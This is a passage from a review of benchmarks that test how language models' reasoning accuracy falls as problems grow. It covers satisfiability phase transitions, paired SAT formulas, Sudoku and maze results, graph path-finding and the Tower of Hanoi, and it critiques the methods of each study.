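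Accuracy also depended on the form of the objective. GPT-5.1 found the best answer to 77% of problems with a simple sum to minimise or maximise and 83% of those where pairs of choices interact, but only 56% of those where the aim was to improve the worst case, for instance by making the last job finish as early as possible. Jiang and colleagues argue that in worst-case problems a single local error can decide the result. But six of the eight worst-case problems involve scheduling or packing without overlaps, which are also hard because of their constraints. Across all models, 31.7% of the failures to produce a valid answer came from breaking a rule about time, order or overlap, although only nine of the 43 problems have such rules. Scheduling could therefore account for much of the apparent effect of the objective.

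In another 12.6% of those failures to produce a valid answer, the model reached the token limit before finishing. The rest had other causes, so a higher limit alone would not have prevented them.

### Logic grids and proofs

Two other benchmarks use larger and larger instances of a single kind of reasoning problem. One of them, *ZebraLogic* (Lin, Le Bras and colleagues, 2025), uses puzzles in which clues such as "the Norwegian lives next to the blue house" determine who lives where and owns what. If each house has a different value for each attribute, a puzzle with five houses and five attributes has 120⁵, or about 25 billion, possible arrangements. Lin and colleagues reported that accuracy fell as the puzzles grew. Yang and colleagues object that skill at one puzzle may not carry over to other problems, and their own results support this because the ranking of models changes from one problem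 to another.

The second benchmark consists of the propositional proofs in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, on which Gemini 3.1's accuracy declined only gently. Evidently, a newer model can delay the steep drop in accuracy until problems are larger, or make the drop less steep, but its accuracy still declines.

### Hard puzzles of fixed size in April and October 2026

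In *Lattice Deduction Transformers*, Davis, Haller and colleagues (2026) tested leading language models on the same three kinds of puzzle in April and October 2026, as a comparison for a small neural network built to solve puzzles. Sudoku-Extreme has difficult 9×9 Sudoku grids, most with more than 50 of the 81 cells blank. Snowflake puzzles are a Sudoku variant that uses the digits 1 to 6 on a board of hexagons. Maze-Hard asks for a shortest path through a 30×30 maze, which a fast algorithm can find. Sudoku is NP-complete when the grid can be any size, but these tests hold the size fixed, so each score measures a model's accuracy at only one size.

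| Model and round | Sudoku-Extreme | Snowflake | Maze-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, April | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro, April | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4, April | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, October | 54% (50,794 tokens) | 100% (3,797) | 26% (14,319) |
| GPT-6 Astra, October | 68% (28,336 tokens) | 100% (2,303) | 26% (11,906) |
| GPT-6.1 Sol, October | 44% (18,797 tokens) | 96% (2,447) | 12% (11,457) |

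The figures in brackets are mean output tokens per puzzle. Each model attempted 200 puzzles of each kind in April and 50 in October. Sampling error can't explain the change on Sudoku, because a model that solves none of 200 puzzles probably has a true accuracy below 2%, while one that solves 27 of 50 probably has a true accuracy between 40% and 67%. The October samples are too small to rank Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, whose ranges overlap.

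The conditions only partly match. Davis and colleagues give one set of prompts for both rounds, with an instruction to reply with only the finished grid. They specify high reasoning effort, a limit of 100,000 output tokens and a one-hour time limit for October, but none of these for April. The Snowflake puzzles also changed. The April puzzles came from an earlier generator that used one fixed layout for each size, and some had extra digits filled in. A simple solver had to guess at least once on every October puzzle.

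The April scores of zero on Snowflake are probably not a good measure of ability. The October models solved nearly all of a set chosen for difficulty, using only a few thousand tokens. Three leading models from six months earlier solved none of 200 puzzles, some with extra help, which suggests that they had little room to reason or that something else about the setup held them back. The rise from 0% to 54% or 68% on Sudoku therefore probably reflects both better models and more generous conditions, in unknown proportions.

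In October, Claude Opus 5.5 failed on 23 Sudoku puzzles, hitting the token limit on 14 of them. It solved 75% of the 36 it finished, using an average of roughly 32,000 tokens each, and only three of its answers broke a row, column or box rule. On the same puzzles, GPT-6.1 Sol broke such a rule in 12 answers, and another 11 of its runs ended in an error at the company serving the model, some after many minutes. Running out of tokens was therefore the main problem for Claude Opus 5.5, while GPT-6.1 Sol gave wrong answers at least as often as it failed to finish.

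In the mazes, each model gave 14 to 21 answers with a valid path that was longer than necessary. Another 16 to 18 answers per model were malformed grids, nearly always because a row had 29 characters instead of 30. These malformed grids are copying errors, unrelated to whether the model had found the path.

### Networks trained on puzzles of known size

Davis and colleagues also trained models themselves, which let them control the instance sizes seen in training. They trained a small language model, Qwen3.5-0.8B, to output a completed Sudoku grid at once, with no written reasoning. They made separate versions for different numbers of randomly chosen blank cells, each trained on 1,000 puzzles and tested on new puzzles with the same number of blanks.

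| Blank cells | Solved at the first attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 98.6% |
| 4 | 84.1% |
| 8 | 78.6% |
| 16 | 55.9% |
| 32 | 8.7% |
| 45 to 64, original hard puzzles | 0.0% |

A likely reason for this decline is that filling many cells requires a sequence of deductions, and a model that answers at once has a fixed number of layers in which to make them. Unfamiliar sizes can't explain the decline, because every version was tested at the size it had trained on. Mistakes in a long chain of thought can't explain it either, because the models answered without one. The last row differs in more than size, because the original puzzles were selected to need long deductions.

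The team's network has about a thousandth as many parameters and reasons in steps. It keeps a list of the digits still possible in each cell. At each step it crosses some out, and if that does not solve the puzzle, it guesses the digit in one cell. When it detects a contradiction, it starts again. Trained on 1,000 hard puzzles, without the usual rotated and relabelled copies, it solved 96.5% of new ones.

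This network searches by design, so its behaviour on larger puzzles is directly relevant to what a decline in accuracy means. Davis and colleagues trained it on Snowflake boards of four to six hexagons, with at most 36 cells, and tested it on larger boards.

| Hexagons | Solved | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 99.3% | 0.7% |
| 8 | 93.9% | 6.1% |
| 9 | 78.4% | 17.4% |
| 10 | 50.0% | 30.9% |

The remaining attempts ran out of time. The search loop was the same at every size, but the network became less reliable at choosing which digits to cross out and which grids to accept as the boards grew less like those it was trained on. When the team trained it on boards of six to eight hexagons instead, it solved 98.9% of boards with ten.

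This system follows a procedure whose individual steps are learned patterns, so the usual contrast between following a procedure and matching patterns doesn't describe it well. Those steps work best near the instance sizes in its training data. A language model's accuracy could decline for the same reason. Its error rate per step would then rise with instance size, and its accuracy would fall faster than a constant error rate predicts, as DeepSeek-R1's did on 3-SAT.

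## Satisfiability experiments that separate size from difficulty

Larger instances are usually both longer and harder to search, so increasing size alone can't show which of the two lowers a model's accuracy. Satisfiability problems let experimenters separate the two effects. They can add clauses while keeping the number of variables fixed, add variables while keeping the clause density nearly constant, or change which variables share a clause while keeping the numbers of variables and clauses nearly the same.

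### Changing the density of small formulas

Hazra and colleagues kept their formulas small, with three to ten variables, and varied the density from 1 to 11 clauses per variable, so the longest had 110 clauses. They generated 60,000 formulas and tested five models from 2024 and early 2025 on a random sample of about 5,000. In the main version of the task, each clause became one diner's preferences. For example, "nachos or ratatouille or not pie" described a diner who likes nachos and ratatouille and dislikes pie. The model had to choose dishes so that every diner had at least one preference met, or return empty lists if no such menu existed.

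GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.0 Flash and DeepSeek-V3 did well at low and high densities but fell to about 10% in the hard region around the phase transition, where some formulas have a solution and others don't. Solved examples in the prompt made no difference there. DeepSeek-R1 also struggled in this region but scored higher there than the other four did on easy formulas. The team generated the formulas with its own unpublished program, so none of the models could have memorised the answers.

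Hazra and colleagues argue from these curves that difficulty explains the decline better than size does. Accuracy recovered at higher densities, even though a formula gets longer as its density rises. If long prompts had caused the failures, accuracy should have kept falling up to density 11.

Part of that recovery may come from the scoring. An empty list counts as correct when a formula is unsatisfiable, and nearly every high-density formula is unsatisfiable, so a model can score well on them without solving anything. Models other than R1 sometimes declined to work through long formulas. In one transcript, with ten variables and 49 clauses, the model wrote that solving the problem by hand was impractical and returned an empty list. The recovery was also less general in the team's earlier paper, *Can Large Language Models Reason?* (2024), where only GPT-4 improved again at high density and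 the other models kept getting worse.

A strategy with almost no reasoning would produce the same dip. Suppose the model that makes 20 random guesses at a ten-variable formula answers "no solution" if they all fail. At density 1, about a quarter of assignments work, so it nearly always finds one. At density 8, at least 97% of formulas have no solution, so its default answer is nearly always right. At the density where half the formulas have a solution, it scores only slightly above 50%, because it gets the unsatisfiable half right but rarely finds a solution in the other half.

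The dip is therefore weak evidence that the models were searching and failed because the search was hard, since a solver hardly has to search with ten variables. The dip fits better with Hazra and colleagues' interpretation that four of the five models relied on statistical regularities that are missing near the transition.

The results on satisfiable formulas alone support this reading, because "no solution" is never the right answer there. The four conventional models did better when a larger share of assignments satisfied the formula, both inside and outside the hard region, as one would expect if they were guessing. R1's accuracy stayed level. A complete search finds a solution whether there is one or a hundred, provided it has time to finish, so a model that searched this way with occasional mistakes would be expected to have level accuracy. This doesn't prove that R1 ran a complete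 search. Ten variables have only 1,024 assignments, and R1 could write up to 32,000 tokens, so it could have tested a good share of them by trial and error.

The experiment provides little evidence about the effect of size alone. Its main results combine all the sizes. The sample averaged about 25 formulas for each combination of size and density, which is too few to draw a separate curve for every size.

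### Adding variables

Zhang and colleagues tested formulas with far more than ten variables. Their first experiment used 75 variables and five densities, with 320 formulas at each density. They asked each model whether the formula was satisfiable, for an assignment if one existed, and how many times it had branched and backtracked. A conventional solver's branch count peaked near a density of 4.26, but the models' reported counts did not. The reported counts are poor evidence of how the models worked, since a model can write down any number, and Zhang and colleagues left them out of their later analysis.

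Their second experiment raised the number of variables from 5 to 140 in thirteen steps, with 70 formulas at each size. All the formulas were unsatisfiable, but their densities were between 3.5 and 4.0, where most random formulas have a solution, so a model that judged by density would get them wrong. Accuracy fell as the formulas grew, with sharp drops starting at 25 variables. GPT-5, o1, o3-mini and DeepSeek's reasoning model held up better than the conventional models. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Haiku failed almost completely on the larger formulas.

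The right answer in this experiment was always "unsatisfiable", so a model's score is how often it gave that answer. In the 75-variable experiment, most models had called nearly every problem satisfiable, while o1 had answered "unsatisfiable" more readily than the other leading models. That tendency alone would raise o1's score here, and o1 is the model that Zhang and colleagues tested up to 140 variables.

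The formulas also differed in more than size. The transition from mostly satisfiable to mostly unsatisfiable gets sharper as variables are added, so an unsatisfiable formula with a density below 4.0 is much rarer at 140 variables than at 10. The prompt was also a problem, because it asked for a step-by-step method but told models to output only the requested items with no extra explanation. A reasoning model can still think at length before it answers, but a conventional model that obeys has to answer almost at once, so its failure is weak evidence of what it could do with a written chain of thought.

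Models also favor "satisfiable" in other tests. *SATBench* (2025) turns formulas into logic puzzles in everyday language. On its hard puzzles, models averaged 67.3% accuracy when a solution existed and 39.3% when none did. The paper suggests that unsatisfiable puzzles are harder because a model must rule out every assignment. That may be part of the reason, but the two figures average only 53%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A model that ignored the puzzle and answered "satisfiable" 64% of the time would score nearly the same, with 64% and 36%.

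### Paired formulas

Zhang and colleagues' third experiment controls for this bias by pairing each unsatisfiable formula with a satisfiable one. A program changed one literal in a randomly chosen clause, or deleted a clause, until a conventional solver confirmed that the new formula had a solution, which never took more than one edit. The two formulas have the same variables and almost the same density, so a model that relies on length or density gives the same answer for both and gets one wrong.

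Three variables are enough for an example. There are eight ways to write a clause with A, B and C, since each can appear with or without "not", and each clause rules out exactly one of the eight assignments:

1. A or B or C
2. A or B or not C
3. A or not B or C
4. A or not B or not C
5. not A or B or C
6. not A or B or not C
7. not A or not B or C
8. not A or not B or not C

Together the clauses rule out every assignment, so the formula is unsatisfiable. Removing the "not" before C in the last clause makes it a copy of clause 7. Then no clause rules out A = B = C = true, and the formula has exactly one solution.

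The Accurate Differentiation Rate (ADR) is the share of pairs in which a model judges both formulas correctly. Random guessing gives an accuracy of 50% but an ADR of 25%. The table compares ADR with ordinary accuracy for several ways of answering. The last two rows assume that errors on the two formulas are independent.

| Way of answering | Right on satisfiable | Right on unsatisfiable | Accuracy | ADR |
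|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "satisfiable" | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0% |
| "Satisfiable" 80% of the time, at random | 80% | 20% | 50% | 16% |
| Coin flip | 50% | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Never misses a solution, but invents some | 100% | 60% | 80% | 60% |
| Equally reliable on both | 90% | 90% | 90% | 81% |

At 25 variables and above, every model except GPT-5 had an accuracy of around 50%, and the conventional models typically had an ADR below 20%. Blind guessing that favours one answer would produce both figures. The result for DeepSeek's reasoning model is the most surprising, because DeepSeek-R1 solved 97% of the 30-variable formulas in Yang and colleagues' benchmark. Those formulas had one clause per variable and always had a solution, whereas Zhang and colleagues' formulas had nearly four clauses per variable and half had no solution, so the number of variables alone is a poor guide to where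 a model fails.

GPT-5, released in August 2025, did much better at 25 variables. Its ADR of 79% would mean about 89% accuracy on each kind of formula if its errors were unrelated and equally common on both. Its ADR of 35% at 50 variables is harder to interpret, because only about 20% of the runs finished. If the 35% covers finished pairs alone, GPT-5 got five of roughly 14 pairs right, while random guessing would get three or four. The figure therefore can't show whether GPT-5 could still tell the two kinds of formula apart when it finished. Most of its failures at 50 variables were unfinished runs, which is more consistent with a shortage of time or tokens than with pattern matching.

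The satisfiable partners are also harder than they look. The original formula had no solution, so any assignment that satisfies the edited formula must violate the original version of the edited clause. Every solution must therefore give that clause's three variables the same values, which rules out seven-eighths of the possible assignments.

Zhang and colleagues argue that ADR measures reasoning where accuracy misleads. This is clearly true for biased models, but for a model without a strong bias, ADR mostly restates accuracy on a harsher scale. They applied the same method to colouring 30-node graphs, where GPT-5 had an accuracy of 77% and an ADR of 60%, and took the gap as a sign that accuracy overstates reasoning ability. But if errors on the two members of a pair were independent, a model with 77% accuracy would get both right about 59% of the time (0.77 × 0.77), which would produce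 nearly the same gap.

A model can also get a high ADR without proving that the unsatisfiable formula has no solution. It could look for a satisfying assignment and answer "unsatisfiable" whenever it gives up.

### 2-SAT against 3-SAT

2-SAT, which has two literals per clause, can be solved quickly, so it can be used to check whether the need for exponential search explains the models' loss of accuracy. The clause "A or B" means that if A is false, B must be true, so setting one variable can force a chain of other values. The solver tries at most two values for each variable. If a value leads to no contradiction, the solver keeps it and the values it forced, and never has to undo them. If both values lead to contradictions, the formula is unsatisfiable.

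GPT-5 kept a high ADR on 70 pairs of 2-SAT formulas at each size up to 50 variables. DeepSeek's reasoning model became unstable at 25 variables. Claude Opus 4 failed on nearly all pairs beyond ten variables, mainly because it seldom recognised an unsatisfiable formula. 2-SAT doesn't require exponential search, so that can't explain the failure. The cause could be a bias towards answering "satisfiable" or mistakes in following chains of implications.

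The 2-SAT and 3-SAT formulas differ in length as well as in the search they require, which weakens the apparent evidence that GPT-5 can keep track of 50 variables and fails on 3-SAT because of the search. Random 2-SAT has a phase transition at one clause per variable. A 50-variable formula near that point contains about 100 literals, fewer than a ten-variable formula in the 3-SAT experiment, while the 50-variable 3-SAT formulas contained 525 to 600 literals. If Zhang and colleagues drew their 2-SAT formulas from near the transition, GPT-5 had far less to read and check in them, and slips alone could explain part of the difference in its results.

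Hazra and colleagues tested models on 2-SAT formulas with at most ten variables. R1 was almost perfect at every density, while the other models' accuracy dipped near the transition at one clause per variable. 2-SAT can be solved in polynomial time, so a dip at the transition doesn't require an NP-hard problem. It can appear wherever the right answer is hard to guess from the density. In Horn-SAT, each clause has at most one literal without a "not", so a solver can start with every variable false and change only those that a clause forces to be true. R1 was also almost perfect on this problem, and the other models' accuracy showed no clear pattern with density.

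Difficulty can also vary within 2-SAT. *Evaluating Robustness of Reasoning Models on Parameterized Logical Problems* (Es-sebbani, Marquer and colleagues, 2026) introduces a generator that controls the size of the cycle of implications that makes a formula contradictory. Experimenters can use it to lengthen the chain of deductions a model must follow without relying on the density of a random formula.

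### Equal density, unequal solver effort

Density and solver effort are linked in random formulas, so to separate them Verma used the two kinds of graph-based formula mentioned earlier. In both, each edge of the graph can be on or off, and each node has a rule that the number of its edges that are on must be odd or must be even. An edge that is on adds one to the count at both of its ends, so the counts over all nodes always add up to an even number. If an odd number of nodes must have an odd count, the rules can't all be satisfied.

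In the formula, each edge is a variable, and each node with three edges becomes four clauses, one for each forbidden setting of those edges. A graph with 16 such nodes gives 24 variables and 64 clauses, a density of about 2.67 clauses per variable.

The shape of the graph determines how much work a solver has to do. One of Verma's graphs is a ladder, with two rails joined by rungs. Cutting it between two rungs severs only the two rails, so a solver can work from one end to the other, keeping track of only a few edges at a time. The other graph is an expander. Its nodes also have about three edges each, but dividing them into two large groups always cuts many edges. A solver can't split the problem into nearly separate parts, and the number of combinations it must rule out grows exponentially.

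On average, the solver Glucose ran into 3.3 times as many dead ends on expander formulas as on ladder formulas at 12 variables, and 51.4 times as many at 60. The expanders were also much harder for five other solvers at the larger sizes. If the same formulas are hard for language models and solvers, the models should judge the ladder formulas more accurately. Verma tested three conventional models on formulas with 12 to 30 variables, 60 of each kind.

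| Formulas | Llama 3.3 70B | Llama 4 Maverick | Mistral Large 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, satisfiable, density 3 | 92% | 100% | 38% |
| Random, unsatisfiable, density 6 | 27% | 0% | 2% |
| Expander, unsatisfiable | 18% | 53% | 30% |
| Ladder, unsatisfiable | 38% | 22% | 47% |
| Ladder minus expander | +20 points | −32 points | +17 points |

Pooled over the three models, the difference was only 1.7 points, but this average combines sizeable effects in opposite directions for Llama 3.3 and Llama 4, which sampling error is unlikely to explain. The graph did affect the models' accuracy, but not in the way it affected the solver's performance. Density was no better at predicting the models' accuracy. The random unsatisfiable formulas were the densest and the easiest for Glucose to refute, yet two of the three models got almost all of them wrong.

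This test supports only limited conclusions. At the sizes the models saw, Glucose hit only about three and a half times as many dead ends on the expanders as on the ladders. The 51-fold gap appears at 60 variables, where Verma did not test accuracy. Verma also scored only the verdict, and both kinds of graph formula were always unsatisfiable, so each accuracy figure is again the rate at which a model answered "unsatisfiable". The experiment did not include satisfiable partners for a paired test like Zhang and colleagues', although changing the demand at a single node would make any of these formulas satisfiable.

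The models may also not have been searching. Llama 3.3 wrote a median of about 555 tokens per formula, while Glucose typically hit more than 100 dead ends on a 24-variable expander. If a model doesn't search, there is no reason to expect formulas that require long searches to be harder for it. The one reasoning model in the accuracy test, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, gave no readable verdict on 78% of the formulas, and Verma excluded it from the main results. Including it raises the pooled difference only to 2.5 points.

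Formulas that are hard for a solver may not be hard for a model, even one that reasons soundly. Solvers like Glucose build their proofs by resolution, which combines "A or B" with "not A or C" to get "B or C". Any such proof for an expander formula is exponentially long. But the argument about odd and even totals takes only a few sentences and works equally well on both graphs. A model that used it would solve both kinds of formula equally easily, apart from the work of reconstructing the graph from the clauses.

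*Beyond Clause Count*, a 2026 workshop paper, argues the opposite, that the length of the proof a formula requires is a useful guide to where language models fail. It also uses formulas built from graphs, and finds that formulas with the same number of clauses can differ substantially in difficulty for language models depending on the graph. Verma's results agree that the graph matters, but the two studies disagree about whether proof length is the reason. Verma points out that the formulas in *Beyond Clause Count* were matched only on the number of clauses and still varied in number of variables, prompt length and clause width, any of which could make one family of formulas harder for a model. Verma matched formulas more closely and found no consistent effect of proof length, but tested models that give short answers. Neither study settles the question for models that write long chains of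 thought.

Verma's measurements of token use come closer to doing so, since they include a reasoning model, Nemotron 3 Ultra. With a budget of 16,384 tokens, it wrote a median of 8,385 tokens on expanders and 9,998 on ladders, although the ladders were easier for the solver. With a budget of 32,768 tokens and larger formulas, it wrote more on expanders (19,976) than on ladders (17,889), but the difference could have been due to chance. These medians leave out answers that reached the limit or gave no verdict. If the hardest formulas used up the budget, leaving them out would hide some of the effect. Still, a model that imitated Glucose step by step should have shown a clear gap at the larger sizes.

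### Pigeonhole formulas with new labels

A further experiment by Verma changed only how formulas were written. Pigeonhole formulas state that each of n + 1 pigeons has its own hole although there are only n holes. This is obviously impossible, but solvers that rely on resolution need exponentially long proofs to show it. Verma took five of these formulas, with three to seven holes, and made 15 new versions of each by renumbering the variables and shuffling the clauses and the literals within them. These changes do not affect whether a formula has a solution or how long its shortest resolution proof is.

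Llama 3.3 classified all five original formulas correctly but only 6.7% of the new versions. A general procedure for satisfiability would not depend on the numbering. The most likely explanation is that the model recognised the usual layout of a famous problem and gave its usual answer of "satisfiable" when that layout was gone.

Llama 4's accuracy could not fall on the relabelled formulas because it got all five originals wrong. It rose from zero to 6.7%, but we can't tell from this result whether the model handles relabelling well.

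Verma then tested whether the layout alone would mislead the models, using satisfiable formulas that resemble pigeonhole formulas. Llama 3.3 wrongly called 19% of them unsatisfiable, compared with 2% of random satisfiable formulas of the same size and density. For Llama 4 the two rates differed by only 2 points. Llama 3.3's 17-point gap is much smaller than the fall after relabelling. If Llama 3.3 had relied only on the layout, it should have called most of the lookalikes unsatisfiable, so it must also have responded to something that distinguished them from real pigeonhole formulas.

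### Whether the solver's hard region is hard for models

Hazra and colleagues conclude that language models do worse near the phase transition, as solvers do. Zhang and colleagues found no such pattern at 75 variables. *SATURN* (2025), which uses satisfiability problems to train reasoning models, rejects the transition as a guide to difficulty, arguing that language models don't work through a formula as solvers do. It instead estimates difficulty from the number of variables, the number of clauses and the number of literals per clause. Across its difficulty settings, this estimate accounted for 71% and 72% of the variation in how often two models succeeded within three attempts.

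Much of the disagreement comes from the size of the formulas. At ten variables, every model still solved some formulas, so density could affect accuracy. At 75 variables, most models could no longer tell satisfiable formulas from unsatisfiable ones, so their accuracy could only reflect which answer they tended to give. Neither size is good for testing whether long searches cause failure, because solvers barely search at ten variables and most of the models had failed for other reasons well before 75. The most informative sizes are in between, where a model's accuracy is falling, and that range differs from model to model.

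Results also depend on what the experimenters asked for. A model's accuracy can recover at high density only if it readily answers that no solution exists, and most models in the 75-variable experiment did not. Hazra and colleagues' prompts stressed that option, with the key words in capitals, while Zhang and colleagues' prompt only listed the two verdicts. This may be why models of similar age behaved so differently on dense formulas. Hazra and colleagues also required an assignment for every satisfiable formula, so a guess of "satisfiable" near the transition received no credit, whereas it would often have been correct in a test that asked only for a verdict.

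The type of model makes the largest difference. In Hazra and colleagues' tests, conventional models wrote answers of roughly constant length, and their failures near the transition looked like guessing. R1's performance depended much less on how many solutions a formula had, and Hazra and colleagues found that it wrote more in the hard region. In Zhang and colleagues' 75-variable experiment, GPT-5 was the only model whose share of "satisfiable" verdicts fell steadily as density rose. This roughly followed the true share, although the decline came later and was much more gradual. It is hard to explain these two models' results by surface cues alone. Their remaining failures could come from slips, from stopping early, or from a method that works less well on larger formulas, and we can't tell which from accuracy scores alone.

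## Decline on tasks and puzzles with known efficient methods

Some models also lose accuracy on larger instances of problems that aren't NP-hard and have a fast method, so exponential search can't be the only cause of the decline. This happened to some models on 2-SAT and to others on much simpler tasks. Models from 2025 lost accuracy as they added up longer lists, followed longer paths through a graph, or worked on larger versions of puzzles that a ten-line program can solve. These tasks also make the other causes easier to see, because the experimenter knows which steps a correct solution takes.

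### Sums, brackets, parity and lookup

Laber and colleagues chose four tasks that an ordinary program finishes in one pass through the input. In the addition task, the model sums n whole numbers between 0 and 100. In the brackets task, it decides whether a string of n round, square and curly brackets is properly nested. In the parity task, it decides whether a string of n 0s and 1s has an even or odd number of 1s, and in the lookup task, it finds the number at a given position in a list of n numbers. The team tested five models from the DeepSeek-R1-Distill family of early 2025, which have between 1.5 and 70 billion parameters (internal weights). The input size n ranged from 2 to 500, with 100 random instances of each task at each size.

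The team fitted each model's accuracy with an exponential decay that levels off:

p(n) = p∞ + (p₀ − p∞) × e^(−n/s)

Here p₀ is the accuracy at the smallest sizes, p∞ is the level that accuracy approaches on very long inputs, and s is the decay scale. One version of the fit uses the same p∞ for all five models, and the other uses a separate p∞ for each. The table gives the decay scales, in items, from whichever version better predicted results left out of the fit.

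| Parameters | Addition | Lookup | Brackets | Parity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 26 | 75 | 27 | 25 |
| 7 billion | 67 | 202 | 42 | 81 |
| 14 billion | 131 | 615 | 39 | 57 |
| 32 billion | 212 | 287 | 45 | 42 |
| 70 billion | 364 | 679 | 34 | 103 |

For addition, the decay scale grew roughly as the number of parameters to the power 0.69, with a 95% range of 0.53 to 0.85. At that rate, doubling the parameters multiplies the scale by about 1.6, and a model needs about 2.7 times as many parameters to handle a list twice as long.

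Brackets and parity show no such clear growth, and the range for the exponent includes zero on both tasks. On long bracket strings, the larger models scored near the 50% expected from guessing, while the smaller ones scored near zero because they often gave no answer. When the fit forces all five models to share one final accuracy level, the exponent is 0.69 for both tasks, but much of that apparent gain probably comes from larger models guessing where smaller ones gave no answer.

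Lookup only requires counting to the right position, yet the smallest model's decay scale was just 75 items. A long input can evidently reduce accuracy even when the task needs almost no calculation. The same could happen on a long SAT formula, where a model has to find the relevant clauses repeatedly.

The token limit is probably not the main reason the 70-billion-parameter model lost accuracy on addition. According to the fitted curve for output length, its correct answers averaged about 18,000 tokens for 500 numbers, far below the limit of 75,000. The team measured length only for correct answers, so the wrong ones may have been longer.

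The models also seem to have had a suitable method for the brackets task. The standard method keeps a stack, a list of the brackets still open, and removes the most recent one when its closing bracket appears. Nearly every answer from the larger models mentioned a stack. This suggests that the models failed because they executed the method incorrectly, not because they lacked one.

An exponential fall in accuracy on an NP-hard problem doesn't imply that the number of steps grows exponentially. Under the slip model, accuracy falls exponentially when the number of steps grows in proportion to problem size, and much more sharply when the number of steps doubles with each extra item. A smooth exponential decline would therefore suggest that the language model is not searching exhaustively.

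The scales themselves apply only to these small models. GPT-5 handled far longer lists in the running-total test by Sinha and colleagues.

### Paths through a graph

Finding a path between two nodes in a graph is another problem with a fast method, breadth-first search. It lists all the nodes one edge from the start, then those two edges away, and so on until it reaches the goal. Its running time is proportional to the size of the graph.

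Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, first tested models on the hard part of an older benchmark, NLGraph. OpenAI's o3-mini found a correct path 99% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 96%, compared with 79% for DeepSeek-V3 and 75% for GPT-4o, which are not reasoning models. These graphs have at least 26 nodes but so many edges that most paths are very short.

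To measure difficulty better, the team used lookahead, the number of rounds of breadth-first search needed to identify the correct next step. Suppose node 5 leads to nodes 3 and 4, node 3 leads to 6, node 4 leads to 1, and the task is to get from 5 to 6. The first round reaches 3 and 4 but doesn't show which is correct. The second reaches 6 through 3, so the lookahead is 2. In a single chain of 1,000 nodes, the lookahead is 1 because there is never a choice. The average lookahead in NLGraph's hard graphs is at most about 1.8.

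The team's own dataset, DeepRD, has graphs with lookaheads of 2 to 800 and 2 to 16 edges leaving the start node. Every graph contains a path to the goal, and the model must write out the whole path, so it can't score by guessing "yes". In a second version, each edge becomes a fact about invented categories, such as "if someone is imuack, then they are detmi", and the model must give the next step of a proof.

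The reasoning models' accuracy dropped abruptly once the lookahead was large enough. The models, which included R1, o3-mini and, on a small subset, o3, also failed on long chains. A chain has no wrong branches, so the model only has to keep finding the edge that begins where the last one ended. Those failures therefore can't come from search, but they could come from lookup errors of the kind Laber and colleagues measured, or from stopping early.

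Large lookaheads also require long prompts. A lookahead of 800 requires at least one wrong branch nearly as deep as the right one, so the prompt must list around 1,600 edges or more. The dataset separates search from path length in the chains, but in the branching graphs the two increase together.

Rameshkumar and colleagues also measured the complexity of examples in real knowledge graphs and collections of proofs. Most fell within the range that the models handled, but a minority were far beyond it. They conclude that models fail to generalise past the complexity common in their training data, which is a form of the pattern-matching explanation. The match is suggestive, but longer examples also give a model more chances to slip, which would produce a similar boundary. Training on harder examples is a more direct test. *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up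 To A Limit* (2026) does this with a modified DeepRD, because problems with very large lookaheads are rare in real data. As its title indicates, the training helped only up to a limit.

The number of nodes at which a model fails on graph connectivity means little without the type of graph and the form of the answer. *Are Large Language Models Capable of Deep Relational Reasoning?* (2025) tested DeepSeek-R1 on connectivity and shortest paths. Its average F1 score, which penalises both wrong and missing answers, fell from above 0.7 at size 10 to below 0.2 at size 40, yet the same model scored 96% on NLGraph's hard graphs.

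### A simple method with a long answer

In the Tower of Hanoi, N discs of different sizes sit on one of three pegs. The player must move them all to another peg, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. To do this, the player moves the top N − 1 discs to the spare peg, moves the largest disc to the target peg, and then moves the other N − 1 on top of it. Each extra disc doubles the number of moves and adds one, so N discs take 2ᴺ − 1 moves.

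A player who follows the standard method for the Tower of Hanoi never has to choose between moves or undo one. The puzzle requires no search, but the number of moves in the solution grows exponentially with the number of discs. A 3-SAT answer contains only one value per variable, but finding it can take a long search. A model's failure on ten discs is therefore a very different kind of failure from one on ten variables.

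### Four puzzles of adjustable size

Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) used the Tower of Hanoi and three other puzzles to study how reasoning models handle larger instances. Their paper, *The Illusion of Thinking*, received wide press coverage and prompted several replies.

| Puzzle | Task | Size N | Moves in the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tower of Hanoi | Move a stack of discs to another peg | Discs | 2ᴺ − 1 |
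| Checker jumping | Swap red and blue checkers along a line with one gap | Checkers of each colour | (N + 1)² − 1 |
| River crossing | Ferry actors and their agents across a river, never leaving an actor with someone else's agent unless their own is there | Actor-agent pairs | Roughly proportional to N |
| Blocks world | Rearrange stacked blocks into a target stack | Blocks | Roughly proportional to N |

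The team tested o3-mini at two effort settings, DeepSeek-R1, the 32-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with reasoning switched on. They collected 25 answers per model at each puzzle size. The Claude and DeepSeek models could write up to 64,000 tokens. A simulator checked every move and accepted any valid solution, even if it wasn't the shortest.

Accuracy fell to near zero as the puzzles grew, at a size that depended on the model and the puzzle. On the Tower of Hanoi, the models began to fail at seven or eight discs. R1 solved 18% of the eight-disc puzzles and none with nine. The team also compared Claude with and without reasoning, and R1 with DeepSeek-V3. The models without reasoning did as well or better on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning helped at intermediate sizes, but both kinds failed completely on the largest puzzles.

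The models wrote more reasoning as the puzzles grew, but began to write less near the point where their accuracy collapsed, even though most were far below their token limit. The drop was steepest for o3-mini and mildest for Claude. Shojaee and colleagues interpret the drop as a fundamental limit on how these models scale their reasoning. It is also consistent with the models having learned to stop too soon.

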